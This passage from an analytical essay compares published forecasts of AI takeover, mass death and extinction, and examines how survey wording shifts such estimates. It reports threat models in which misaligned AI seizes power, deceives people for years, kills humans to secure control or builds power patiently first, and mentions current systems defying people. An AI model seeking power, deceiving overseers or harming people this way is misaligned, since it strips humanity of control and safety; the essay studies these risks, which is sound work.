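| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He defines powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. The other causes of mass death include more destructive wars and terrorism during a period of rapid technological change. His 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia.

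Christiano gives a 22% probability of takeover and a 20% probability of mass death, but 9 of those 20 points don't involve takeover. His probability of mass death given a takeover is therefore 11 ÷ 22, or 0.5. Dividing 20% by 22% gives 0.91, which overstates that probability because it includes the 9 points. Like the invented forecaster Clara's 0.8, this ratio can't be used to convert between the two estimates, because takeover and mass death can each happen without the other.

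Christiano's 11% estimate covers the ten years after powerful AI is built, while his 22% estimate has no stated time limit. When a reader asked about this, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability falls within those ten years, so the difference in time frames hardly affects the ratio of 0.5.

He also said that "most" means more than half of humanity, and that his 20% is fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expects to die on average. The two numbers would be equal if every disaster killed either everyone or no one, although other mixtures of disasters could also make them equal. He gave no separate figure for extinction, so his 0.5 is an upper limit on how often he thinks a takeover would cause extinction within the ten years. When he added up the 46%, he treated the 9% for mass death without a takeover as a probability of extinction, but admitted that this was imprecise.

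Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He might answer 50% to a question one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, without learning anything new. If his ratio varies that much, it could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. Only the 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build is closely related to his work, and he advised against deferring even to that.

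### A reply with similar numbers

One commenter responded to Christiano with a breakdown that includes more of the working. The commenter set aside 33% for outcomes that fit none of the categories. Within the remaining 67%, people misusing AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If that did not happen, AI had a 40% chance of taking over the world before anyone solved the alignment problem. These steps reproduce the commenter's totals:

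Takeover = 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 24%

Doom = 24% + (0.67 × 0.1) = 31%

In about half of the takeovers the commenter imagined, many people live reasonable lives afterward. The commenter therefore put the probability of everyone dying at 15–20%, well below the 31% for doom. Dividing 15–20% by the 24% for takeover gives 0.63–0.83, which is too high for the same reason as Christiano's 0.91. Half of 24% is 12%, so the other 3 to 8 points must come from something other than takeover, presumably misuse. Dividing by the 31% for doom gives 0.48–0.65, which is a safer estimate because everyone dying is one form of doom.

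The similarity to Christiano's figures is weak evidence that either forecaster is right. The commenter had already read Christiano's estimates and thought the resemblance mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject. If half of the 33% set aside ended with everyone dead, the extinction estimate would rise by more than 16 points, to double the original.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

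In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2025, its researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power and estimates how many people die. Assuming a takeover avoids the problem of overlapping outcomes. He puts the chance of extinction in that scenario at about 25% and expected deaths at about 50% of the people now living.

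The 50% is an average death toll, so it should not be read as a 50% chance that most people die. The same average could come from half of takeovers killing everyone and half killing nobody, or from every takeover killing half of humanity. Greenblatt reaches it by considering three causes of death:

| Cause, given a takeover | A large fraction of people die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
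| AI systems want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure | 5%, if industrial expansion has not caused extinction |

Industrial expansion is the largest contributor to extinction. AI systems that controlled the whole planet might build so much industry that the oceans boil or the biosphere disappears. If they had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die as a by-product. But building shelters for people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use, so even a very weak motive to spare people might be enough.

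Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that such a motive exists, because the AI systems may care slightly about people or may be rewarded by others for keeping humans alive. The reward could come, for example, from aliens they meet later, or from distant civilisations with which they never communicate but whose choices they can predict. He then gives a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AI systems are impatient, are racing against rivals, or never get round to such a low priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to 70%.

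He gives a 30% chance that some AI systems would care a good deal more than this, which lowers his estimate for an insufficient motive from 20% to about 15%. The chance that people survive industrial expansion rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Other AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which raises the chance of survival a little more. His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

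He thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want people dead, but training could leave them with strange goals that concern humans. The takeover itself could also be deadly, since killing people might make it easier to win or keep power, and failed takeover attempts by other AI systems might kill many people. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average.

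The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths in a takeover to about half of humanity.

Greenblatt's numbers do not include the probability of a 10% catastrophe, but the average death toll limits what it can be. If takeovers without extinction kill 35% of people on average, at least 28% of them must kill more than a tenth. With a smaller share, the average would be below 35% even if those takeovers killed almost everybody and the rest killed exactly a tenth. Counting the takeovers that cause extinction, at least 46% of all takeovers would therefore involve a 10% catastrophe. For disasters that involve a takeover, Greenblatt's ratio of extinction to 10% catastrophe is between 0.25 and 0.55.

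His definitions make that range less exact than it looks. He counts extinction caused by the takeover up to 300 years afterwards, whereas the tournament's last date was 2100 and its 10% catastrophe had to happen within five years. His definition of death is also unusually broad. It includes changing someone's mind without consent so much that they become a very different person, and digitally copying someone's brain if they would object to the result after reflection. But he would not count humanity as extinct if everyone agreed to become a digital copy, even though no biological humans would be left.

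Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* low-effort, and he soon became more pessimistic in the comments under it. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If both figures concern industrial expansion, they replace his earlier 25% and 15%, and adding the other two causes would raise the chance of extinction after a takeover to about a third. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

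### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a takeover by misaligned AI is overwhelmingly likely to end in extinction, which implies a ratio of extinction to takeover close to 1. Greenblatt finds this implausible. He agrees that AI systems with all the power and no motive to spare humans would kill everybody, but disagrees about whether they would have such a motive.

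His opponents in the comments focus on what a small amount of caring would accomplish. One of them points out that a billionth of everything an AI system could reach might still be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI system could prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but prefer the extra galaxy to either. The commenter compares this with a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

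Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, where an agent will make small sacrifices for something even after learning that it is very rich. Few people, even among those who usually decide by adding up benefits, would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He thinks AI systems could easily acquire some respect for what existing people want. The comparison with humans is his best evidence, but it is a single example. Humans also evolved in groups whose members depended on one another, so the commenters have good reason to doubt that AI training would produce the same attitude.

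An AI could also satisfy a weak motive without keeping people alive in any way they would recognise. If it values human company, it might prefer simulated humans who praise it. If aliens would trade for a record of humanity, frozen brains or stored digital copies might be worth as much to them as a living population. Greenblatt agrees that storing people only as copies that are never run would count as death, but he replies that running the copies, or keeping people physically alive, would take so few extra resources that any real concern for human wishes should be enough for the AI to do it.

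These disagreements can change the ratio greatly. A reader on Redwood Research's page gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care even a little, because the reader found every proposed reason unlikely. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep his 20% chance that such a motive proves too weak, the motive would save people in about 10% of takeovers instead of about 70%. Extinction would then be the most likely outcome of a takeover, even if the two agreed about everything else.

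Another argument for expecting extinction is that an AI system might kill people to secure its takeover. A system only slightly more capable than humanity would face the risk that people might launch missiles or build a competing system, and killing nearly everyone with an engineered virus would remove that threat. Greenblatt points to human coups, which often kill few people, as evidence that the safest way to seize power can be fairly bloodless. A commenter's objection seriously weakens this comparison, because coup leaders usually need people to rule over and trade with, while an AI system with enough robots would not.

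But an early mass killing would also alert the survivors and might provoke a stronger response. Greenblatt argues that a patient AI system could build up its power until killing people made almost no difference to its chances. He also thinks a nuclear war started by an AI system would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. That could easily be a 10% catastrophe, and whether it led to extinction would depend on how the AI system treated the survivors.

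None of these arguments justifies a ratio very near 1 or very near 0. The argument for near-certain extinction assumes that AI systems will have almost no lasting concern for people, but nobody has shown that training reliably produces such systems. The argument for survival depends on motives that nobody has observed in an AI system with power over humanity, or on trade with beings that may not exist.

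### Levin's two outcomes

John Clark Levin, who discusses AI on the forum LessWrong, answered Greenblatt in 2026 with a forecast that has very little probability in the middle:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept alive in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of humanity | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity | 63% |

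This is a version of the two-peaked model. Levin gives a 37% chance that more than 1% of people die, and 29 of those 37 points are for extinction or something close to it, a ratio of 0.78. The ratio of extinction to a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people must be between 0.78 and 1, because some of the other 8 points may involve fewer deaths than that. Both ratios would be lower without the cases that leave a zoo-like remnant, but Levin doesn't say how much of his 29% those cases represent.

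He puts expected deaths given a takeover at around 89%, much higher than Greenblatt's 50%. Levin doesn't show this calculation, but his numbers reproduce it if the 37% contains every takeover and disasters in the middle group kill half of humanity on average:

(29% + 0.5 × 8%) ÷ 37% = 89%

If that is how he calculated it, he gives no probability to a takeover that kills less than 1% of people. Greenblatt considers nearly bloodless takeovers possible, so part of the gap between their averages would come from which takeovers they include.

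Levin's main argument is that people would fight back desperately if, for example, the oceans began to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat they posed. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would need to care about humans just enough to spare some but not all of them.

However, a war that humans won could still kill a billion people, as could several failed takeover attempts. Either would be a 10% catastrophe without extinction. The argument also assumes that people would discover the danger while they could still resist. If AI systems had gradually taken control of armies and factories, the survivors might pose no threat worth eliminating.

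He adds that complex systems can limit the damage until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, after which the death rate may rise more than tenfold. Armies protect civilians until they lose, and massacres may follow. This is a good reason to expect the death toll to jump once humanity's defences collapse, but a weaker reason to expect it to reach 100%, because past pandemics and massacres have left survivors.

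Levin compares AI catastrophes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half of the passengers. He argues that a superintelligence would either be too constrained or well-meaning to kill many people, or be able to kill humanity many times over. But everyone on an aircraft is in the same crash, while eight billion people are spread across very different places, and a force that destroys a city may leave a distant village untouched. The comparison works best for an AI system that makes the whole planet uninhabitable or deliberately searches for survivors.

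Finally, Levin thinks a rogue AI might behave irrationally. Today's systems sometimes defy people after slipping into a delusional or malicious persona, so a future system might kill everyone even when sparing them would take almost no resources. This weakens Greenblatt's argument about shelters that need few resources. But irrational behaviour could also interrupt an extermination or lead an AI to reveal itself before it was ready, so it does not clearly raise the odds of extinction relative to a lesser disaster.

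### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He was then working at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. For each step, he estimated the probability that it would happen given all the earlier ones:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
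|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build advanced AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
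| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last two rows give the ratio between two of Carlsmith's estimates. Given power-seeking that does over $1 trillion of damage, his probability of an existential catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. Every existential catastrophe in his breakdown also counts as a case of such damage, because each step presupposes the previous ones.

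Carlsmith's 13.5%, or about 14%, is for AI systems doing a trillion dollars of damage in 2021 prices, which they could do without killing anybody. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of a 10% catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100. The two figures are close but measure different outcomes, so they don't show agreement. Carlsmith's estimate for a 10% catastrophe would presumably be lower than 14%, which would make his ratio to that endpoint higher than 0.38. His report doesn't give that estimate, so the ratio can't be calculated.

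Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of extinction either, because he uses Ord's broader definition of existential catastrophe. AI systems could permanently disempower humanity through largely peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services, and developers might succeed in training them not to harm people directly but fail to stop them from seeking power. Converting his estimate into a probability of extinction would require multiplying it by the chance that disempowerment kills everyone. Multiplying the 5.4% for disempowerment by Greenblatt's 0.25 gives 1.4%, and multiplying it by Levin's 0.78 gives 4.2%. Carlsmith's six steps don't indicate which of these, if either, he would accept.

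In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He published only the new total, so it is unclear which steps had changed. If he had only become more confident that people would build such systems, the ratio would still be 0.38. Dividing the new 10% by the old 13.5% would give 0.74, but the two figures come from different years, and he may never have held both estimates at once.

### How the reviewers changed the last steps

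Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers, to fill in the same steps. It also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect answers from superforecasters. The table multiplies each reviewer's first four probabilities to get the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, and the last two to get the ratio:

| Forecaster | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment, given the damage | Existential catastrophe, given disempowerment | Ratio |
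|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 40% | 95% | 0.38 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 47% | 95% | 98% | 0.93 |
| Eli Lifland | 39% | 80% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Neel Nanda | 14% | 64% | 98% | 0.63 |
| Christian Tarsney | 8.8% | 50% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 1.8% | 30% | 75% | 0.23 |
| David Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.005 |
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 10% | 5% | 40% | 0.02 |

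Nanda and Carlsmith give nearly the same probability of a trillion dollars of damage, but Nanda's probability of an existential catastrophe is 9%, nearly twice Carlsmith's. The superforecasters' probability of the damage is also close to Carlsmith's, but their ratio of existential catastrophe to damage is a nineteenth of his. In the tournament's forecasts for 2100, by contrast, experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether the catastrophe would end in extinction.

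Kokotajlo and Lifland, the two reviewers who thought the damage most likely, also have the highest ratios, and Thorstad has the lowest figure in both columns. People who expect more AI disasters may also expect a larger share of them to become permanent. If that is generally true, applying a pessimist's ratio to an optimist's catastrophe estimate would overstate the optimist's probability of the worse outcome.

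Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explains his low estimate for disempowerment. He expects other AI systems, governments and armies to keep a misaligned AI in check, as countries and companies do with one another today. If one system caused havoc, people could block shipments of computer chips, bomb its data centres or use specialised AI systems for cyber defence. He thinks a takeover would require either a very sudden jump in one system's abilities or many different AI systems deceiving people in the same way for years.

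Carlsmith replied within the review that many AI systems could hold one another in check while people lost power to all of them, just as humans as a group control the fate of chimpanzees although no single human rules the world. He added that the systems would not need to conspire, because if nobody had discovered how to build a safe one, all of them would be unsafe for the same reason.

Aschenbrenner also hopes that a frightening failure would lead governments to halt development before anything worse happened. That would make the ratio low, since AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without disempowering humanity. Carlsmith answers that few systems may be powerful enough to frighten the whole world into stopping but too weak to disempower humanity. Levin makes a similar but more extreme point about disasters that kill half of humanity, while Carlsmith's concerns economic damage and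 political reactions. Carlsmith still expected most high-impact failures to stop short of permanent disempowerment.

Forecasters disagree about values as well as facts in the final step, which asks whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' median probability was only 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Aschenbrenner gave 50% because he thought the AI systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than human values. Two people could therefore agree on how many humans would die or lose power but have different ratios because they judge the resulting future differently.

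### Do the steps add up?

Some forecasters' overall estimates differ from the product of the probabilities they gave for each step. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Dividing that 65% by his 47% for the damage gives 1.4, but the ratio cannot exceed 1 when one outcome is a subset of the other. His overall estimate may include routes to disaster outside the six steps, and he worried that splitting an argument into many stages makes people underestimate the probability of its conclusion.

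Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for each step gives 0.2%, but their median when asked directly about the existential catastrophe was 1%. Their ratio is therefore 0.02 or 0.10, depending on which figure is used. A group's medians for the steps don't have to multiply to its median for the outcome, but individual answers were also inconsistent. One superforecaster's steps multiply to about 0.4%, while their direct answer was 15%.

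A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that multiplying so many probabilities had made Carlsmith's total too low. Carlsmith replied that treating the argument as a single claim can hide how many things have to go wrong. Another commenter noted that good forecasters often break arguments down this way, though usually into fewer than six steps. Any such error would affect the ratio less than the total, because the ratio uses only two steps. If every step were 10% too low, the total would be 47% too low and the ratio 19% too low.

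Carlsmith also told the commenters that he considered 0.1% to 40% a reasonable range for the total. That range is too wide to treat 0.38 as accurate to two decimal places.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay addressed to Open Philanthropy, separates disasters by cause and by whether humanity could recover. In its estimates, the probability of a catastrophe through loss of control over AI is 9.1%, of which 5.7 percentage points are unrecoverable, a ratio of 0.63. For other AGI-related disasters, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse, the figures are 16.9% and 6 points, a ratio of 0.36. Combining all causes gives 0.45, which is too low for loss of control and too high for the other disasters.

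### Which ratios can be compared

The table collects the ratios with the endpoints that each one connects.

| Forecaster | Graver endpoint ÷ lesser endpoint | Period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Most humans dead through takeover ÷ takeover | About ten years after powerful AI | 0.5 |
| Commenter replying to Christiano | Everyone dead ÷ doom | None given | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research | Extinction ÷ takeover | 300 years after takeover | 0.25 |
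| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research | Extinction ÷ more than 10% dead, given takeover | 300 years after takeover | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Levin | Extinction or a tiny remnant ÷ more than 10% dead | None given | 0.78 to 1 |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe ÷ $1 trillion of damage | By 2070 | 0.38 |
| Superforecasters, Carlsmith's steps | Existential catastrophe ÷ $1 trillion of damage | By 2070 | 0.02, or 0.10 from the direct answer |
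| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Unrecoverable ÷ any catastrophe, through loss of control | None given | 0.63 |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters used the same endpoints, cause and date, so their ratios are directly comparable. Greenblatt's and Levin's ratios to a 10% catastrophe are roughly comparable, although Greenblatt considers only takeovers and Levin's extinction figure includes cases where a remnant survives. These two ranges do not overlap, but they might if Levin counted only extinction. If cases with a surviving remnant made up half of his 29%, his ratio could be as low as about 0.4, which is within Greenblatt's range.

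Christiano's ratio of 0.5 and Greenblatt's of 0.25 both use takeover as the lesser catastrophe, but Christiano's is the chance that a takeover kills most people, while Greenblatt's is the chance that it kills everyone. The two researchers may not disagree, because Greenblatt's figures are consistent with anything from a 25% to about a 78% chance that a takeover kills more than half of humanity, and Christiano's 50% is well inside that range.

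Greenblatt's and Levin's ratios to a 10% catastrophe are the most comparable to the tournament's, which were 0.18 for superforecasters and 0.25 for AI experts by 2100. It is unsurprising that theirs are higher, because the tournament also counted AI-assisted wars and pandemics that most people would survive. The commenter's ratio and the one for unrecoverable catastrophes each use a lesser endpoint that no other row uses, so neither can be used to check the rest.

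## How the wording and format of a question change the ratio

Some of the differences between these ratios may come from how people were asked to give their estimates rather than from what they believe. Greenblatt assumed a takeover and then estimated how many people would die, while the tournament's participants answered separate questions about extinction and catastrophe. Experiments on other questions show that differences like this can greatly change the probabilities people give, and the ratio changes unless both probabilities change by the same factor.

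### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that question format had a very large effect on the public's answers. Alongside the 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, whom Williams describes as largely from the UK and the US. Their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

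The institute then asked the same group in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their estimates as a "1-in-X" chance.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Size of the fall |
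|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |
| AI ÷ any cause | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |

Estimates of a 10% catastrophe also fell sharply. The effect on the ratio of extinction to catastrophe depends on how far each answer falls:

New ratio = old ratio × (fall in catastrophe ÷ fall in extinction)

Suppose a forecaster first puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and of extinction at 2%, a ratio of 0.2. If only the extinction estimate falls, by a factor of 600,000, the new ratio is about 0.0000003. If the catastrophe estimate also falls, by a factor of 60,000, the ratio is 0.02. If both fall by the same factor, it stays at 0.2. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives medians only for extinction, so they don't show which of these cases is closest to what happened.

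AI's share of extinction risk hardly changed, even though both of the probabilities used to calculate it fell sharply. A ratio can therefore be much more stable than the estimates behind it. But this ratio compares two causes of the same outcome, and people may treat two extinction scenarios alike while treating a disaster with survivors differently.

A ratio can also look stable because respondents have stopped distinguishing between the questions. When the institute removed the rarest events from its list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability left on the list. Anyone who does this for both extinction and catastrophe has a ratio of 1 only because they consider both very unlikely.

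The experiment changed both the units and the examples, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed out that people usually see percentages when an event has a fair chance of happening, such as an election win, and odds when it is very rare, such as a lottery win. Someone who wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" might write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives some support for this, reporting that people generally perceive a 5% risk as smaller than a risk of 1 in 20.

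Another reader thought the examples were the stronger influence and proposed testing this with two groups. One group would see the same rare events as percentages, with death from lightning at 0.0003%. The other would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples were responsible, researchers could change people's ratios by choosing which events to list.

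### Are experts less affected?

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably mattered less in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than educated members of the public are.

The reader who had raised the problem accepted this but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be huge. Suppose asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' extinction estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. If their catastrophe estimate fell by only a factor of 100, the ratio of extinction to catastrophe would fall from 0.18 to 0.018.

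In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. He described a larger study, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, of how people estimate low probabilities that researchers can check, such as the chance of death by lightning. In the forecasts collected by then, from a few hundred people, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. The study could identify a better format, but it wouldn't show how much the tournament's format affected its ratios.

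Other errors probably raise the ratio. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people often ignore tiny probabilities in everyday life but give them too much weight when asked about them. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a related problem at the ends of the scale. A forecaster whose true estimate is close to zero has much more room to err upwards than downwards, so low estimates tend to be too high.

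Extinction is the less likely of the two outcomes, so an error of a given size distorts its estimate proportionally more. A forecaster who would, on careful reflection, give 0.1% to extinction and 2% to a catastrophe has a ratio of 0.05. If an error adds half a percentage point to both answers, they become 0.6% and 2.5%, and the ratio rises to 0.24. This is almost the same as the ratio of the tournament's AI experts for 2100, although nothing suggests that such an error produced theirs.

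### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has tested different wordings on specialists. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Three versions of a question asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and different respondents answered each one:

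| Cause named in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than AI advances causing either outcome in any way. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances, and the mean was 1.2 times as high. Because the respondents came from the same pool of researchers, the wording is a more likely explanation than a real difference in belief.

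However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, because rounding can turn a modest shift in opinion into a move from 5% to 10%.

In a statement that DailyAI reproduces, AI Impacts said that it often asks about a topic in several ways and that here it got "consistent answers". Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Those answers are consistent enough to show whether many researchers take the danger seriously, but a conversion factor needs more precision because doubling the numerator doubles the ratio.

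Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question more generally. Framing that makes extinction in particular seem more plausible would also raise the ratios.

The latest survey in the series dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis included 1,580 researchers. The median answer to the general question about future AI advances was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean for the three versions together was 18.2%, based on 1,489 answers. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

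Wording may still have affected the answers in 2024, even though the means were nearly identical. In 2023 the versions about loss of control and the next 100 years had a combined mean of 16.9%, close to the general question's 16.2%, because one was higher and the other lower. Separate medians for the three versions would show whether the same thing happened in 2024.

The general question's median also doubled between the two surveys, while its mean rose by about an eighth. Any ratio with the median as its numerator would have doubled unless its denominator had also changed.

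The researchers' answers about timing depended even more on wording. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in earlier results. The definitions differ, so some gap may be reasonable, but a gap of decades suggests that wording affects experts too.

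Comparing separate surveys is a poor way to measure these effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so nobody can tell how much of the gap was due to the altered question.

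### Naming the parts of an event

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people give an event a higher total probability when a question names its parts. Participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Some gave an average of 58% to natural causes. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but the more detailed one produced a total about 1.26 times as high.

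Tversky and Koehler argued that this happens because people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Naming heart disease brings to mind cases that "natural causes" does not. Something similar may have happened in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where "inability to control" AI suggests a specific way things could go wrong.

The finding leads to different predictions for three ways of asking about extinction. To illustrate, we can assume that a forecaster has a ratio of 0.2 and that naming the parts always multiplies a total by 1.26.

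If a survey asks about extinction alone and lists ways it could happen, such as an engineered pandemic or machines that change the atmosphere, the extinction estimate should rise. Dividing it by an estimate for a "10% catastrophe" whose possible causes aren't listed gives a ratio of 0.25. If the survey instead splits the catastrophe into extinction and disasters with survivors, the catastrophe total should rise, and the ratio falls to 0.16. If the survey asks directly how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction, listing places where people might survive should lower the answer, and listing ways the last survivors might die should raise it.

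In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo seems to predict the opposite. He suggested breaking the extinction question into several parts and expected this to produce much lower estimates. He suspected that many forecasters who think they are estimating extinction are picturing the deaths of 99% to 99.99% of people, whereas the tournament's definition required about 99.99994%.

Both predictions can be right because they concern different ways of dividing an event. Tversky and Koehler divided an event into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, so people add the probabilities. Grilo wants to divide extinction into stages that must all happen, so people multiply the probabilities. A researcher could therefore raise a forecaster's ratio by listing the routes to extinction, or lower it by listing the stages extinction requires, without giving the forecaster any new information.

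### The pull towards an even split

People also tend to give probabilities that are closer to an equal share for each category offered. In five studies, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that the probability people gave to the same event changed with how the researchers divided up the possibilities. They proposed that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little. The tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

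Fox and Clemen connected their work to a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues. Participants estimated how often various faults would explain a car's failure to start. When the list was complete, they gave "all other problems" about 8%. When the researchers removed several faults from the list, that category should have risen to about 47%, but participants gave it only 14%.

A simple formula shows how the drift would affect forecasts. If *b* is someone's belief, *n* is the number of categories and *w* is the strength of the pull, then:

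Answer = (1 − w) × b + w ÷ n

A forecaster might believe that a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people has a 5% chance and extinction a 1% chance, a ratio of 0.2. Separate questions each have two categories, "yes" and "no", so both answers move towards 50%. A combined question has three categories: no catastrophe, catastrophe with survivors, and extinction. A question conditional on a catastrophe has two, extinction and survival.

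| Way of asking | Ratio with no pull | Pull of 2% | Pull of 10% | Complete pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate questions | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1 |
| One question with three categories | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Conditional question | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

These are predictions, since none of the AI studies described so far assigned forecasters at random to the three formats. They suggest that answers to separate questions, which the tournament used, are the most easily distorted. Moving a 1% belief 2% of the way toward 50% adds about one percentage point, which roughly doubles it. Answers to the conditional question are distorted much less because the belief it asks about is 20%, which is closer to 50%.

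That advantage could disappear if the pull is stronger for conditional questions. Forecasters may have thought a lot about whether AI will cause a catastrophe but very little about what would happen to the survivors, and Fox and Clemen found more drift where people knew less. With a pull of 50%, the conditional answer would be 0.35, slightly worse than the result from two separate questions with a pull of 2%.

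One question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey asked researchers to assume machines better than humans at every task and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. An even split would give each outcome 20%, but the median for the worst was 5%, the same as for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. This is some evidence that the format doesn't strongly pull answers toward an even split, although the questions differ in other ways that could have hidden such an effect.

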